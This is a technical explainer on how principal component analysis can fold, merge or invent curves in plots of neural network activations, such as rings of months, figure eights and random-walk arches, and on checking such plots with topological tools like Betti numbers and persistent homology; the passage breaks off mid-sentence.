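# Checking PCA pictures of curved neural representations with topology

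## Learned representations as shapes, and what a projection can do to them

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers at every layer. To learn how a network represents a concept, such as the month of the year, researchers collect these lists for many inputs and look for patterns. Nobody can view thousands of dimensions, so they usually reduce each list to two or three numbers and plot those. The standard tool is principal component analysis (PCA), the linear projection that keeps the most variance for a given number of dimensions. If the plotted points form a ring or a curve, researchers often report that shape as a finding about the network. Topology, the study of which features of a shape survive bending and stretching, can be used to check these plots because some of its methods count the holes in a set of points without projecting them.

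### Activations as a cloud of points

An activation is the list of numbers that a network produces at one layer for one input. A list of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, so the activations for many inputs form a point cloud, a finite set of points with neighbours, gaps and perhaps a recognisable outline. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, describe the same practice in neuroscience, where each axis represents the activity of one neuron.

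The linear representation hypothesis is the simplest account of what such a cloud contains. Under this hypothesis, every concept has a direction in the space, and the further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. This suits concepts that are either present or absent, such as whether a text is in Arabic. Months fit poorly, because arranging them in order along one direction puts January and December at opposite ends, though they are adjacent in the year. A ring keeps every month beside its two neighbours, but it needs at least two dimensions. Hue is also cyclic. Historical years and temperatures have a linear order and could lie on a straight line, but in trained networks they often lie on a curve.

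*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the months as a ring, in calendar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces such rings to a pattern in text: how often two months occur together depends on the interval between them.

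A representation manifold is the smooth curve or surface on which researchers assume the activations for one varying concept lie. They observe only points. The months that Engels and colleagues plotted cluster at the corners of a twelve-sided polygon, with nothing between them, so anyone who draws a circle through the corners is adding arcs that the data don't show. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the arcs of the similar weekday ring and found that it behaves more like seven separate states. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, acknowledge in a footnote that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope".

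Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, state the assumption precisely. They treat a concept as a set of values with a distance between any two of them. For months numbered 1 to 12, a suitable distance is the smaller of |x − y| and 12 − |x − y|, which puts December one step from January. They suppose that values and activations (scaled to length one) correspond one to one and continuously, so that a small change of value makes only a small change in the activation. If the set of values is also closed and bounded, the activations must form a shape with the same topology as the concept, such as a loop for the year or a curve with two ends for a stretch of history. To see whether this was plausible, they fed the dates from "1st January" to "31st December" to an OpenAI embedding model, which returns 3,072 numbers for each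 text. A three-dimensional PCA plot showed a loop, though it was bent and clearly not a circle.

### Dimension, distance and "the same shape"

The loop of months has intrinsic dimension one, because a single coordinate, the time of year, is enough to locate any point on it. A surface has intrinsic dimension two. The surrounding space has as many dimensions as the activation has numbers, which is 3,072 for the dates. The loop spans a number of dimensions between these extremes, two if it is a flat circle and more if it bends out of its plane. PCA finds this span, as Chung and Abbott point out, but finding the curved surface itself generally takes a nonlinear method.

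Modell and colleagues suggest that a network bends a loop that could lie flat because this helps the next layer, which uses activations largely through weighted sums of their coordinates. These sums can compute more functions of a concept's value when its curve winds through more dimensions. On a flat circle of months, any weighted sum of the two coordinates rises and falls exactly once a year, so a sum that peaks at both solstices needs a loop with some component that goes round twice a year.

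Bending a manifold also makes straight-line distance differ from geodesic distance, which is measured along the manifold. If the months are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, January and February are 0.518 apart in a straight line and 0.524 apart along the arc, while January and July are 2 apart in a straight line and 3.14 along the arc. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared both measures in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, using questions such as "What is four months after January?". They fitted one curve to the activations and another to the model's output probabilities. Geodesic distances on the two curves correlated at 0.89. The correlation was only 0.53 when they used straight-line distance between activations instead, so for months, distance along the activation curve better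 predicts how much the model's outputs differ.

Two shapes have the same topology if one can be continuously deformed into the other without tearing or gluing. Strictly, there must be a continuous one-to-one map between them with a continuous inverse. A circle has the same topology as a wobbly loop in 3,072 dimensions, but not as a line segment, because turning the circle into a segment requires a cut.

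Betti numbers, written (b0, b1, b2), summarise part of this. They count a shape's connected pieces, its independent loops and its enclosed voids.

| Shape | Intrinsic dimension | (b0, b1, b2) | A concept with this shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | a person's age |
| Disc | 2 | (1, 0, 0) | hue together with saturation |
| Circle | 1 | (1, 1, 0) | month of the year |
| Sphere (surface only) | 2 | (1, 0, 1) | direction in space |
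| Torus (surface only) | 2 | (1, 2, 1) | month together with hour of the day |
| Figure eight | 1, except at the crossing | (1, 2, 0) | no common one; a picture of a loop can look like this |

The torus has one loop around the ring and another around the tube. Different Betti numbers prove that two shapes differ. However, the segment and the disc share all three numbers, so equal Betti numbers do not prove that two shapes are the same.

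Taken literally, twelve points are twelve separate pieces with no loop. Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of deep neural networks*, therefore treat a cloud of activations as a noisy sample from an underlying shape. They estimate that shape's Betti numbers with persistent homology, which records the distance scales at which pieces, loops and voids appear and vanish in a point cloud.

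### Three kinds of damage

A flat picture of the months can change the distances between them, merge parts of the loop that are far apart along it, and change the number of holes. All three can happen in one small example.

Karkada and colleagues derive, for months, a closed loop whose coordinates oscillate once a year, twice a year and so on, with shrinking amplitudes. Keep the first two frequencies only, and let the second have half the amplitude of the first. Write θ for the time of year as an angle, with January at 0° and 30° for each month. Every month then sits in four dimensions at

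(cos θ, sin θ, ½ cos 2θ, ½ sin 2θ).

This loop never crosses itself and has one hole. A flat picture keeps only two of the four coordinates, so how the loop looks depends on which two.

Projecting onto cos θ and sin θ gives the familiar ring. The months remain distinct and the ring keeps its hole, but the projection shortens some distances more than others. Neighbouring months are 28 per cent closer together than in the full space, and months a quarter of a year apart are 18 per cent closer, while opposite months are exactly as far apart as before. Modell and colleagues found a similar distortion in the published ring of months in Mistral 7B. In two components it looks like a plain circle, but the third component shows the loop weaving up and down.

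If the plotted coordinates are ½ cos 2θ and ½ sin 2θ, the picture is again a ring with one hole and evenly spaced months. But the year goes round this ring twice, so January lies on July, February on August, and so on. The outline alone doesn't show this overlap; the points would need labels or colours.

The pair cos θ and ½ cos 2θ gives an open arc with no hole, in which February lies on December and March on November. The pair cos θ and ½ sin 2θ turns the loop into a figure eight, which has two holes instead of one because April and October meet at the crossing.

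PCA would show the familiar ring here, because those two coordinates hold 80 per cent of the variance. But real clouds vary in more than the month. Engels and colleagues found that the first principal component of such clouds mostly tracked how strongly the concept was present, and that the ring usually showed best in the second and third. A plot of the first two components would therefore show the ring from the side.

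The three kinds of damage need separate checks, because a picture can avoid one and still have another. The doubled ring, for example, has the correct number of holes but puts every month on top of its opposite. However, a linear projection is continuous, so it can change the number of holes in a loop only if two of the loop's points land on the same spot. Nonlinear pictures don't have this constraint and can lose the hole without any overlap by tearing the loop between December and January.

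Different checks therefore catch different faults. Counting holes detects the open arc and the figure eight but misses the doubled ring. Comparing each point's neighbours before and after the projection detects the doubled ring. Neither check detects the unevenly shrunken ring, because the projection preserves its number of holes and each point's neighbours. Detecting it requires comparing the distances themselves.

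### From the picture to the intervention

These faults matter more because researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute, use the pictures as evidence and not only as illustrations. Bhalla and colleagues present PCA plots of Llama 3.1 8B's activations for ages, temperatures, days and colours as evidence of curved structure. They then shift activations from the centre of one group of points to the centre of another and report that the model's outputs change smoothly along the way.

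Steering means shifting a model's activations to change its output. The common method adds a fixed vector, which moves the activation in a straight line. If a concept lies on a curve, the line soon leaves it. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives an example from a small model trained to predict video frames of a car in a valley. Straight paths between the activations for two car positions passed through regions where the predicted image was garbled. Some paths ran into the activation for a third position, and the car jumped there.

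Wurgaft and colleagues measured the effect for the months of the year. They reduced the activations to 64 dimensions with PCA, averaged them for each answer, fitted a smooth curve through the twelve averages, and moved the activation along that curve in 50 steps. Probability shifted from month to month in calendar order. When they moved the activation along straight lines instead, probability jumped between non-adjacent months, and the outputs were about three times as far from the curve of the model's ordinary answers (1.09 against 0.36 on their measure). *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a task that aimed to steer a model's output towards a chosen probability distribution.

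Wurgaft and colleagues used three dimensions only for display and fitted the curve in 64, which avoids most of the distortion described above. Someone still has to decide whether the curve closes and in what order it passes through the points. For months, both are known from the calendar. For a concept whose structure isn't known in advance, the picture may be the only guide, and a false crossing can lead to the wrong curve. Someone who saw the figure eight without labels could easily mistake it for two touching loops and fit a steering path that runs from March through April into November.

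## How PCA overlaps and flattens a curved manifold

In the example of the months, the distortion depended on which two coordinates were plotted. PCA chooses the coordinates based only on how much the points vary in each direction. Some of the distortion in a PCA plot results from this rule, and the rest would occur under any linear projection to so few dimensions.

### From a cloud to a plane

Take N activations of n numbers each. The first step of PCA is to subtract the average activation from all of them, which moves the centre of the cloud to the origin. The next is to compute the covariance matrix

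C = (1/N) Σ x xᵀ,

where the sum runs over the centred activations x. The diagonal of this n-by-n matrix holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries record how far pairs of coordinates rise and fall together. The diagonal adds up to the total variance, which is also the mean squared distance of the points from the centre.

Now choose a direction, written as a vector u of length one. A point's coordinate along u is the weighted sum u·x, and the variance of these coordinates over the cloud is uᵀCu. The direction that makes this variance largest satisfies

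Cu = λu,

so u is an eigenvector of C, a vector that the matrix stretches without turning. The stretching factor λ, its eigenvalue, equals the variance along u. This direction is the first principal component. The second is the eigenvector with the next largest eigenvalue, at a right angle to the first, and so on. A flat PCA plot shows each point's coordinates along the first two, and its explained variance is λ₁ + λ₂ divided by the sum of all n eigenvalues.

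The plane that keeps the most variance also leaves the smallest mean squared residual. Each point x splits into Px, the part that lies in the plane, and Qx, the residual that the plot discards. These parts are at right angles, so Pythagoras's theorem gives |x|² = |Px|² + |Qx|². Averaging this over the cloud shows that the total variance equals the kept variance plus the mean squared residual. The total is the same for every plane, so maximizing the kept variance minimizes the mean squared residual. *Distributed Principal Component Analysis for Wireless Sensor Networks* starts from the residual and derives the same eigenvector equation.

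*Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (Pottier, Lesueur and Thorin, 2026) describes PCA as a linear autoencoder. An autoencoder combines an encoder, which reduces each point to a few numbers, with a decoder, which tries to rebuild the point from them. If both functions are linear and training minimises the squared error, the result is the PCA plane.

### Which points merge

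Pythagoras's theorem applies equally to the difference between two points:

|x − y|² = |P(x − y)|² + |Q(x − y)|².

The left side is the true squared distance, and the first term on the right is the squared distance in the picture. The picture can therefore shorten a distance but never lengthen it. The distance stays the same if x − y lies in the plane. It drops to zero, and the two points merge, exactly when x − y lies in the discarded directions.

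Two activations merge in a PCA plot if they agree on the two coordinates it shows, even if they are far apart and differ in thousands of others. Whether they merge depends on the direction of the straight line through them, called a secant. In three dimensions, a flat picture merges two points when the viewer looks straight along their secant.

PCA projection can shrink distances but never increase them, so a PCA plot is better evidence for separation than for contact. Two points that are 5 units apart in the plot are at least that far apart in the full space, but two points that touch in the plot could be any distance apart. A false contact can close a hole or create one. For example, a single turn of a shallow spring looks like a ring when seen from its end, even though the two ends of the wire don't meet.

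Even without merging points, a projection can shrink some distances more than others, as it did in the ring of months. *Rehabilitating Isomap* (2020) gives the sine wave (t, sin t) as another example. Plotting only t preserves short distances along the curve at the crests, where the wave is level, but shrinks them to 71 per cent where the wave crosses the axis at 45 degrees. Points spaced evenly along the wave would look bunched in the steep parts, and a reader might mistake the bunches for clusters.

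### How many dimensions are enough

Whether a linear projection merges points depends on how many directions the secants cover. Picking two points on an m-dimensional manifold takes 2m numbers, so the secant directions form a family of at most 2m dimensions. Picking a direction in h-dimensional space takes h − 1 numbers. If h − 1 is greater than 2m, almost every direction is parallel to no secant, and projecting along such a direction removes one dimension without merging any points. *Lectures on Differential Topology* (2019) uses this count. The step can be repeated until 2m + 1 dimensions remain, which is three for a curve and five for a surface.

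This is the linear core of Whitney's embedding theorem. Barański, Gutman and Śpiewak (2018), in *A probabilistic Takens theorem*, quote a general form that also covers sets much rougher than manifolds. For a smooth, closed and bounded manifold of dimension m, almost every linear map to 2m + 1 dimensions is one-to-one, meaning that a map chosen at random is one-to-one with probability one. Dreisigmeyer (2017), in *A Quasi-isometric Embedding Algorithm*, notes that a random projection will therefore normally work.

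For flat pictures of curves, the dimension count falls one short of guaranteeing a view without crossings. A direction in three-dimensional space takes two numbers, and so does a pair of points on a curve, so the directions of the secants, the lines through such pairs, can fill a whole region. From any direction inside that region, the curve appears to cross itself, and moving slightly only shifts the crossing to another pair of points. A knotted loop has a crossing in every flat picture, because any loop with a flat picture free of crossings is unknotted. Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, prove that two separate rings linked like a chain also intersect in every plane projection. If two classes of data formed such rings, no flat linear picture could show them apart.

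Barański and colleagues also prove a result for fewer dimensions. If the projection has more than m dimensions, almost every projection is one-to-one once a set of points with probability zero is left out. In most flat pictures of a curve, any overlaps therefore occur at isolated points rather than along whole stretches. A typical point can still be recovered from its position in the plot, but a count of holes may be wrong, since a single crossing is enough to turn one loop into two. Even this weaker guarantee does not apply to a flat picture of a surface, because both have two dimensions.

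A typical curve in three-dimensional space avoids crossing itself only if it is free to move in all three dimensions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of a counting task in a language model, notes in a footnote that a typical curve on the surface of a sphere crosses itself. Such a curve can move in only two dimensions, although the sphere sits in three.

PCA raises another difficulty, because its directions are not random. They depend on the data, and regular data can lead to one of the rare bad projections. Consider the closed curve

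(10 cos 2t, 10 sin 2t, 5 cos 4t, cos t, sin t),

with t running evenly once round the circle. The last two coordinates keep all its points distinct. But the first three hold 99.1 per cent of the variance, and they all repeat after half a turn. A three-dimensional PCA plot therefore merges every point with the one half a turn away, 2 units from it. Almost any other choice of three directions would have kept them apart. In a real sample, noise would tilt the chosen directions slightly and pull the merged points apart, though perhaps by too little for anyone to see. The theorem offers no help with this, since it says whether points stay distinct and not how far apart they stay. As Dreisigmeyer warns, the distortion can be large, and larger in some parts of a manifold than in others.

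### An ellipse, a figure eight and a torus

The next examples use evenly spaced angles and no noise, so that every number is exact up to rounding.

PCA can flatten a loop into a line. The ellipse (10 cos t, sin t) has variance 50 along its long axis and 0.5 along its short axis. Keeping only the long axis preserves 50/50.5, or 99.0 per cent, of the variance, but turns the ellipse into a line segment from −10 to 10. Each position between the ends shows two points of the ellipse, one from the upper half and one from the lower. The two points that land on the middle of the segment are 2 apart in a straight line and 20.3 apart along the ellipse.

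Projecting onto a different line would not have avoided the overlap. Any continuous map from a loop to a line has a lowest and a highest value, and two arcs of the loop join the points where it reaches them. Each arc must pass through all the values in between, so at least two points of the loop land on each of those values. Barański and colleagues use this argument to show that leaving out a set of probability zero can't remove the overlap. There is no safe level of explained variance either. For an ellipse with half-axes of 100 and 1, the line would capture 99.99 per cent of the variance and still lose the loop.

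**A loop that gains a hole.** The closed curve

(3 cos t, 2 sin 2t, 0.5 sin t)

has variances of 4.5, 2 and 0.125 in its three coordinates. The coordinates are uncorrelated, so they are already the principal components. The curve never meets itself, and it has one loop. PCA keeps the first two coordinates, which hold 6.5/6.625, or 98.1 per cent, of the variance, and they trace a figure eight. The crossing merges the points at t = 90° and t = 270°, where the first two coordinates are both zero. The third coordinate is 0.5 at one of them and −0.5 at the other, so they are 1 unit apart. Along the curve, the distance between them is 10.8, half its entire length.

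This time a better flat picture does exist, but PCA ranks it lower:

| Coordinates kept | Variance kept | Picture | Holes | Distance between merged points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first and second (PCA) | 98.1% | figure eight | 2 | 1 |
| first and third | 69.8% | ellipse | 1 | none merged |
| second and third | 32.1% | figure eight | 2 | 6 |

The plane that explains 69.8 per cent of the variance is the only one of the three that shows the loop as a loop. It shrinks some distances to as little as 12 per cent of their true length, but none to zero. A researcher who compared the planes by explained variance alone would discard it.

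Some curved surfaces give PCA no preferred plane. Let a and b be two independent angles, such as the month of the year and the hour of the day. The points (cos a, sin a, cos b, sin b) form a torus in four dimensions. The four coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance ½, so every direction holds 25 per cent of the total variance and every plane keeps exactly 50 per cent. *Seven confluence principles* explains that when the eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of the axes is as good as any other. In a finite sample, chance variation decides which plane the software returns, and a second sample could give a different one.

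These planes can show quite different shapes. The plane of cos a and sin a shows a circle, in which each point stands for a complete circle of values of b. The plane with coordinates

(cos a + cos b)/√2 and (sin a + sin b)/√2

shows a filled disc with no hole at all. Swapping a and b leaves the picture unchanged, so nearly every position in the disc shows two points of the torus. The centre shows infinitely many, namely all those where a and b are opposite. Some of them are 2.83 apart, the greatest distance between any two points on this torus. Someone who saw only the disc could not tell whether the network had learned a disc or a torus, and trained networks are known to learn either.

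Plotting a third dimension would not solve the problem. Any arrow in a plane that is no longer than 2 can be placed with both ends on a circle of radius 1. An arrow in four dimensions has one component in the plane of each of the torus's two circles, so if it is short enough, it can be placed with both ends on the torus. Every direction is therefore the direction of some secant, and a linear projection merges points whichever direction it discards. A torus can fit into three dimensions, as a doughnut does, but turning this torus into a doughnut requires bending, which a linear projection cannot do.

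### Averages and single pairs

The explained variance is correct in all these examples, but it measures an average over the cloud, whereas a fold depends on particular pairs of points. *ADAGIO* (Błasiok and Tsourakakis, 2016) explains this contrast in terms of distances, noting that PCA minimises the squared distance removed by the projection, summed over all pairs. For the figure-eight curve, the average pair has a squared distance of 13.25 and loses 0.25 of it. The merged pair has a squared distance of 1 and loses all of it. PCA gives that complete loss the same weight as a loss of 1 from a pair whose squared distance is 30, which a viewer wouldn't notice.

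Błasiok and Tsourakakis also show that PCA can shrink the distance between any two points by at most twice the largest discarded singular value of the data matrix. That singular value equals √(Nλ), where N is the number of points and λ is the largest discarded eigenvalue, so the limit becomes looser as the sample grows. For 1,000 points on the figure-eight curve, the limit is 22.4, more than three times the width of the whole curve, which is too loose to be useful. The largest residual gives a far more useful limit. It is 0.5 on this curve, so no distance can shrink by more than 1, and the distance between the merged pair shrinks by exactly that much.

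Błasiok and Tsourakakis projected nine collections of time series, with 500 to about 1,000 measurements per series, onto 20 principal components, ten times as many as a flat plot uses. The projection preserved most pairwise distances fairly well but badly distorted some in the same collections. The distortion was smallest in the collection whose variance was concentrated in the fewest directions. They propose using half of the available dimensions for principal components and the other half for random projections of the residual, which keep some information about the directions PCA discards.

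Other methods replace the average with the worst case. *Rare geometries* (2019) scales all secants to length one and looks for the projection whose shortest projected secant is as long as possible. This criterion rules out the PCA plane of the figure-eight curve because one of the curve's secants has a projected length of zero there. The plane that keeps 69.8 per cent would score higher. The criterion is sensitive to noise because the direction of a secant between very close points is mostly noise, so it is often useful to discard the shortest secants before scaling.

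Pottier and colleagues compared autoencoders on eight datasets, including a helix, a knot, images of handwritten digits and simulated bending of a beam. A linear encoder with a nonlinear decoder rebuilt the data about as well as a fully nonlinear pair, and consistently better than a nonlinear encoder with a linear decoder. These results suggest that linearity is only part of the problem, and that a linear projection can summarize a curved manifold well if it keeps the points distinct and the decoder is nonlinear. For the figure-eight curve, the first and third coordinates determine t, which in turn determines the missing second coordinate. In the PCA plane, however, two different points on the curve land on the same crossing, so no decoder can rebuild both.

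A more basic reason explained variance can't reveal a lost hole is that PCA uses the data only through the covariance matrix, which very different shapes can share. A solid ellipse with half-axes of 14.1 and 1.41 has variances of 50 and 0.5, the same as the hollow ellipse above. Projecting either one onto its long axis keeps 99.0 per cent of the variance, but only the hollow ellipse loses a hole.

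### Recordings and trained networks

Neural activity can have most of its variance in a few dimensions and still lie on a curved manifold. Bouss, Nestler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Neural Manifolds' Properties and Curvatures using Normalizing Flows*, analysed recordings from the visual cortex of resting macaques. In one session with 774 channels, the eigenvalues fell off quickly, which usually counts as evidence that a few dimensions suffice. But the leading components were related in ways that a covariance matrix doesn't capture, such as one component varying with the square of another. A fitted nonlinear model showed curved, saddle-like manifolds. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, conclude from theory that two broad families of codes often observed in the brain produce shapes that standard linear tools would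 miss completely.

Artificial networks may create the same difficulty as part of their normal work. In *Origami in N dimensions*, Keup and Helias (2022) argue that a layer separates classes mainly by folding the data into dimensions it did not previously occupy. If one class lies in the middle of a flat strip of paper and another lies at both ends, no single straight cut can separate them. Once the strip is bent into a V, one cut can separate the middle class, at the tip, from the ends. But the V still looks like a flat strip from above, and if the bend is shallow, PCA will choose roughly that view. Keup and Helias trained a small network to classify poker hands, which it did almost perfectly except for a few rare types. They found the first three principal components "of little use" for seeing how the network did this. They add that a method based on PCA plots assumes that large variance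 is linked to important features.

*The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2023) shows how a PCA picture can mislead at a larger scale. The team trained image classifiers in 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They saved each network about 70 times during training, which gave 151,407 snapshots. Each point in their cloud represents a snapshot's predictions rather than its activations. It lists the probabilities that the network assigns to the ten categories for every image. For the 50,000 training images, that list has 450,000 independent numbers.

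The study's main pictures came from InPCA, a relative of PCA that starts from a distance designed for probability distributions. The study also used standard PCA, which treats the probabilities as ordinary coordinates. Three components accounted for 91 per cent of the variance for the training images and 86 per cent for the test images. Both methods supported the main claim that training stays close to a low-dimensional manifold, and for the test images both showed separate branches for some types of network.

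InPCA showed a cloud of snapshots away from the main manifold for the training images, but PCA did not. The cloud included about 1,500 snapshots, roughly 1 per cent of the total, that did no better than guessing. PCA also misplaced a reference path, the shortest route from uniform guessing to the correct labels. This path is far from all the training trajectories by the study's distance measure, but for the test images PCA drew it close to the trajectories of one small network. PCA also drew marked differences between the trajectories of different network types, although the original distances put them close together.

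Mao and colleagues attribute these distortions to the way PCA measures distance between probability distributions. The exaggerated differences fit that explanation, since a projection alone can't lengthen a distance. The hidden cloud and the misplaced path could also come from the projection. The two pictures differ in both the distance and the projection, so comparing them can't show which is responsible. To separate the causes, we would need to compare the three-dimensional PCA picture with the same ordinary distances in all 450,000 dimensions.

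## Curves that PCA draws from smooth data and noise

The folds and overlaps described so far hide structure in the data. Readers also often make the opposite error of taking a clean arch, ring or wave in a PCA plot for a discovery, when almost any data that change smoothly from one item to the next would have produced it. The projection may be perfectly accurate even when the reader draws the wrong conclusion from the curve.

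### Why smooth data produce waves

PCA normally starts from the covariance matrix, but the matrix of similarities between the N points gives the same picture. If the rows of a matrix X are the centred activations, the similarity matrix G = XXᵀ holds the inner product of every pair of activations, which is large when both lie far from the centre in the same direction. If u is a unit eigenvector of G with eigenvalue μ, then Xᵀu is an eigenvector of XᵀX, which is N times the covariance matrix. The coordinates plotted along that principal component are √μ·u, the eigenvector of G scaled by √μ.

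Now suppose that the items have a cyclic order, as months do, and that the similarity of items i and j depends only on their separation, so that Gᵢⱼ = g(i − j). Every row of G is then the row above it, moved along by one place. Multiplying G by a wave that goes round the cycle k times gives

Σⱼ g(i − j) cos(2πkj/N) = μₖ cos(2πki/N), where μₖ = Σ_d g(d) cos(2πkd/N).

Only the wave's height changes, so it is an eigenvector. The sine wave of the same frequency has the same eigenvalue.

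If similarity fades with separation, slow waves usually have the largest eigenvalues. Neighbouring items take similar values on a slow wave, so their large similarities add up, whereas on a fast wave they cancel. Centring removes the constant wave, so the first two components are the cosine and sine that complete one cycle, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. For example, if two months d months apart have similarity e^(−d/3), this pair holds 60 per cent of the variance and the next pair, which completes two cycles, holds 16 per cent. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives the same link between components and waves for physical systems on regular grids of any dimension.

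A line has ends, so the rows of G don't wrap round and the eigenvectors are only approximately sinusoidal. The slowest wave makes about half an oscillation, rising from one end to the other. The next makes about a full one, so it is high at both ends and low in the middle, or the reverse. Plotting one against the other gives an arch. If the two waves are exactly cos πt and cos 2πt, with t running from 0 to 1, the arch is a parabola, because cos 2πt = 2cos²πt − 1. The first coordinate then determines the second. A reader who doesn't know this may mistake the second coordinate for a separate concept that distinguishes the extremes from the middle, or may think that the two ends are becoming alike.

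### Legislators on a horseshoe

Statisticians call the arch a horseshoe, and hundreds of examples have appeared in fields such as ecology, archaeology and psychology. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) explained in detail an example from 2005 votes in the US House of Representatives. They used the 401 members who had voted on at least 90 per cent of 669 roll calls. The distance d between two members was roughly the share of votes on which they disagreed. They replaced d with 1 − e^(−d), which compresses the larger, less reliable distances. They then drew a map with multidimensional scaling, which places points to reproduce a table of distances. The map showed two horseshoes, one for each party. PCA of the raw votes gave a similar picture.

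Their model of a party has only a left–right scale, with legislators at even intervals from 0 to 1. Each bill has a random cut-point, and legislators on opposite sides of it vote opposite ways. The first two eigenvectors are close to sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½)), which form a horseshoe when plotted against each other. Because 3.67 is slightly more than π, the sine reaches its extremes before the ends of the scale, and the outermost 7 per cent of legislators on each side curl back towards the middle. Ranking legislators by the first coordinate alone would therefore misplace the most extreme ones. Two such parties, with a constant distance between them, produce the twin horseshoes.

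The order along each horseshoe is informative. It mostly agreed with ratings by Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal advocacy group, which were based on 20 important votes. It also reflects a difference that the ratings did not show. Two Republicans had the same rating because each had taken the liberal side three times, but they were 125 places apart in the order because they had never done so on the same bill. The bend adds no second political dimension. Diaconis and colleagues cite follow-up work showing that, for this kind of similarity matrix, the first eigenvector always rises and the second always has a single turning point, so a horseshoe is inevitable.

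However, the path from the left of the party to the right is already curved in the 669-dimensional space of votes, before projection, even though it represents a single scale. Each bill that divides two legislators adds one unit of difference in its own coordinate, at a right angle to all the others, so the path turns a corner at every bill. In the model, the squared distance between two voting records, not the distance itself, therefore grows in proportion to their separation on the political line.

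### Random walks

A random walk in many dimensions has the same geometry. Each step is almost at a right angle to all the earlier ones, so the squared distance between two positions grows in proportion to the number of steps between them. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied such walks because researchers often save a network's parameters throughout training and plot their path with PCA. They proved that, for a long walk with far more dimensions than steps, the position on the k-th component after t of n steps follows cos(πkt/n). The share of the variance in that component is

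6/(π²k²).

This gives 61 per cent of the variance for the first component, 15 per cent for the second and 7 per cent for the third. So a walk with no structure produces a smooth arch in the first two components, which together explain 76 per cent of the variance.

A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these predictions closely. The distribution of the steps hardly matters, as long as they average zero and spread over many more dimensions than there are steps. Adding momentum, so that each step partly repeats the last, does not change the predictions in the limit of a long walk. A pull towards a central point keeps the waves but spreads the variance more evenly among them.

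Any two of these components plotted together trace a Lissajous curve, the figure made by two oscillations at right angles. The plot of the second component against the third is especially misleading because it contains a closed loop. The positions one-sixth and five-sixths of the way through the walk coincide in this plot, although in the full space they are 82 per cent as far apart as the start and the finish. Engels and colleagues usually found their rings in these two components. Projection does not explain the ring for months, because Karkada and colleagues examined the full similarity matrix, without projection, and found that it wraps round from December to January. A ring for a less familiar concept would need a similar check in the full space, for instance with persistent homology.

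Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also examined real training runs, including one of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, trained for 150,000 steps. Its plots from the middle of training strongly resembled those of a random walk. The variance shares did too, except that the first component's share was larger, particularly towards the end of training. A random walk with a steady drift has this pattern, so the larger first component is evidence that training kept moving in a consistent direction, but the arch is not evidence of any further structure, because a random walk also produces one.

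High explained variance is therefore weak evidence that a single path has few dimensions. Mao and colleagues' result is stronger evidence because they pooled snapshots from many training configurations. Three components would hold 83 per cent of the variance of a single random walk, not far short of their figure, but that many independent walks would head in different directions and need far more components.

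Activations can also form such paths. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each layer adds a step to the output of the previous layers. *The purposeful drunkard*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that if a plot of these steps looks like a random walk, the researcher has found no pattern in how the layers process the data.

### Phantom oscillations

Neuroscientists see the same waves in recordings over time. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Shinn applied PCA to signals that were smooth in time or space, and to brief signals that occurred at slightly different times. The components oscillated even though the signals did not. Dyer and Kording discuss Shinn's paper in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (2023).

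Smoothness produces waves for the reason derived above. Shifts also produce waves, but for a different reason, and Konstantin (2012) isolated this effect in a blog simulation. The code draws 50 random values and repeats each five times, which gives a list of 250 numbers with no periodic pattern. It then makes 1,000 copies of the list and rotates each by a random amount. Since every rotation is equally likely, the covariance between two places in the list depends only on how far apart they are. The covariance matrix therefore has the same form as the similarity matrix for months, and its eigenvectors are sines and cosines.

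*From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) describes how to recognise phantom oscillations. Each principal component has its own frequency, and components with lower frequencies explain more variance. Repeating the PCA on held-out data would not expose phantom oscillations, because the held-out data are just as smooth. Dyer and Kording point out that jPCA, a more specialised method that neuroscientists use to look for rotations in neural activity, can also find rotations where none exist.

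Kitouni and colleagues trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei from the numbers of protons and neutrons. When they applied PCA to the vectors the networks had learned for these numbers, they saw a helix, and they had to consider whether it was an artifact of applying PCA to smooth data. Their first argument that it was meaningful was that the networks kept most of their accuracy when only the leading components remained. This shows that the components matter for the predictions, but an artifact could pass the same test, because slow waves summarize any smoothly ordered data well.

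Their other evidence is better. The plots separated even proton numbers from odd ones. Alternation between neighbours is the highest-frequency pattern a sequence can have, so PCA would rank it last if the data were merely smooth. They also fitted a helix to the points and found that stretching it along its axis shifted the predicted binding energy, the energy that holds a nucleus together, by a constant amount.

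### Why months form a circle

Karkada and colleagues show that ordinary text comes close to meeting the condition in the derivation. Their theorem concerns word embeddings, models such as word2vec that assign one vector to each word using only how often words occur near each other. Let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be the frequencies of two words and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which they occur together. The inner products of the learned vectors approximate

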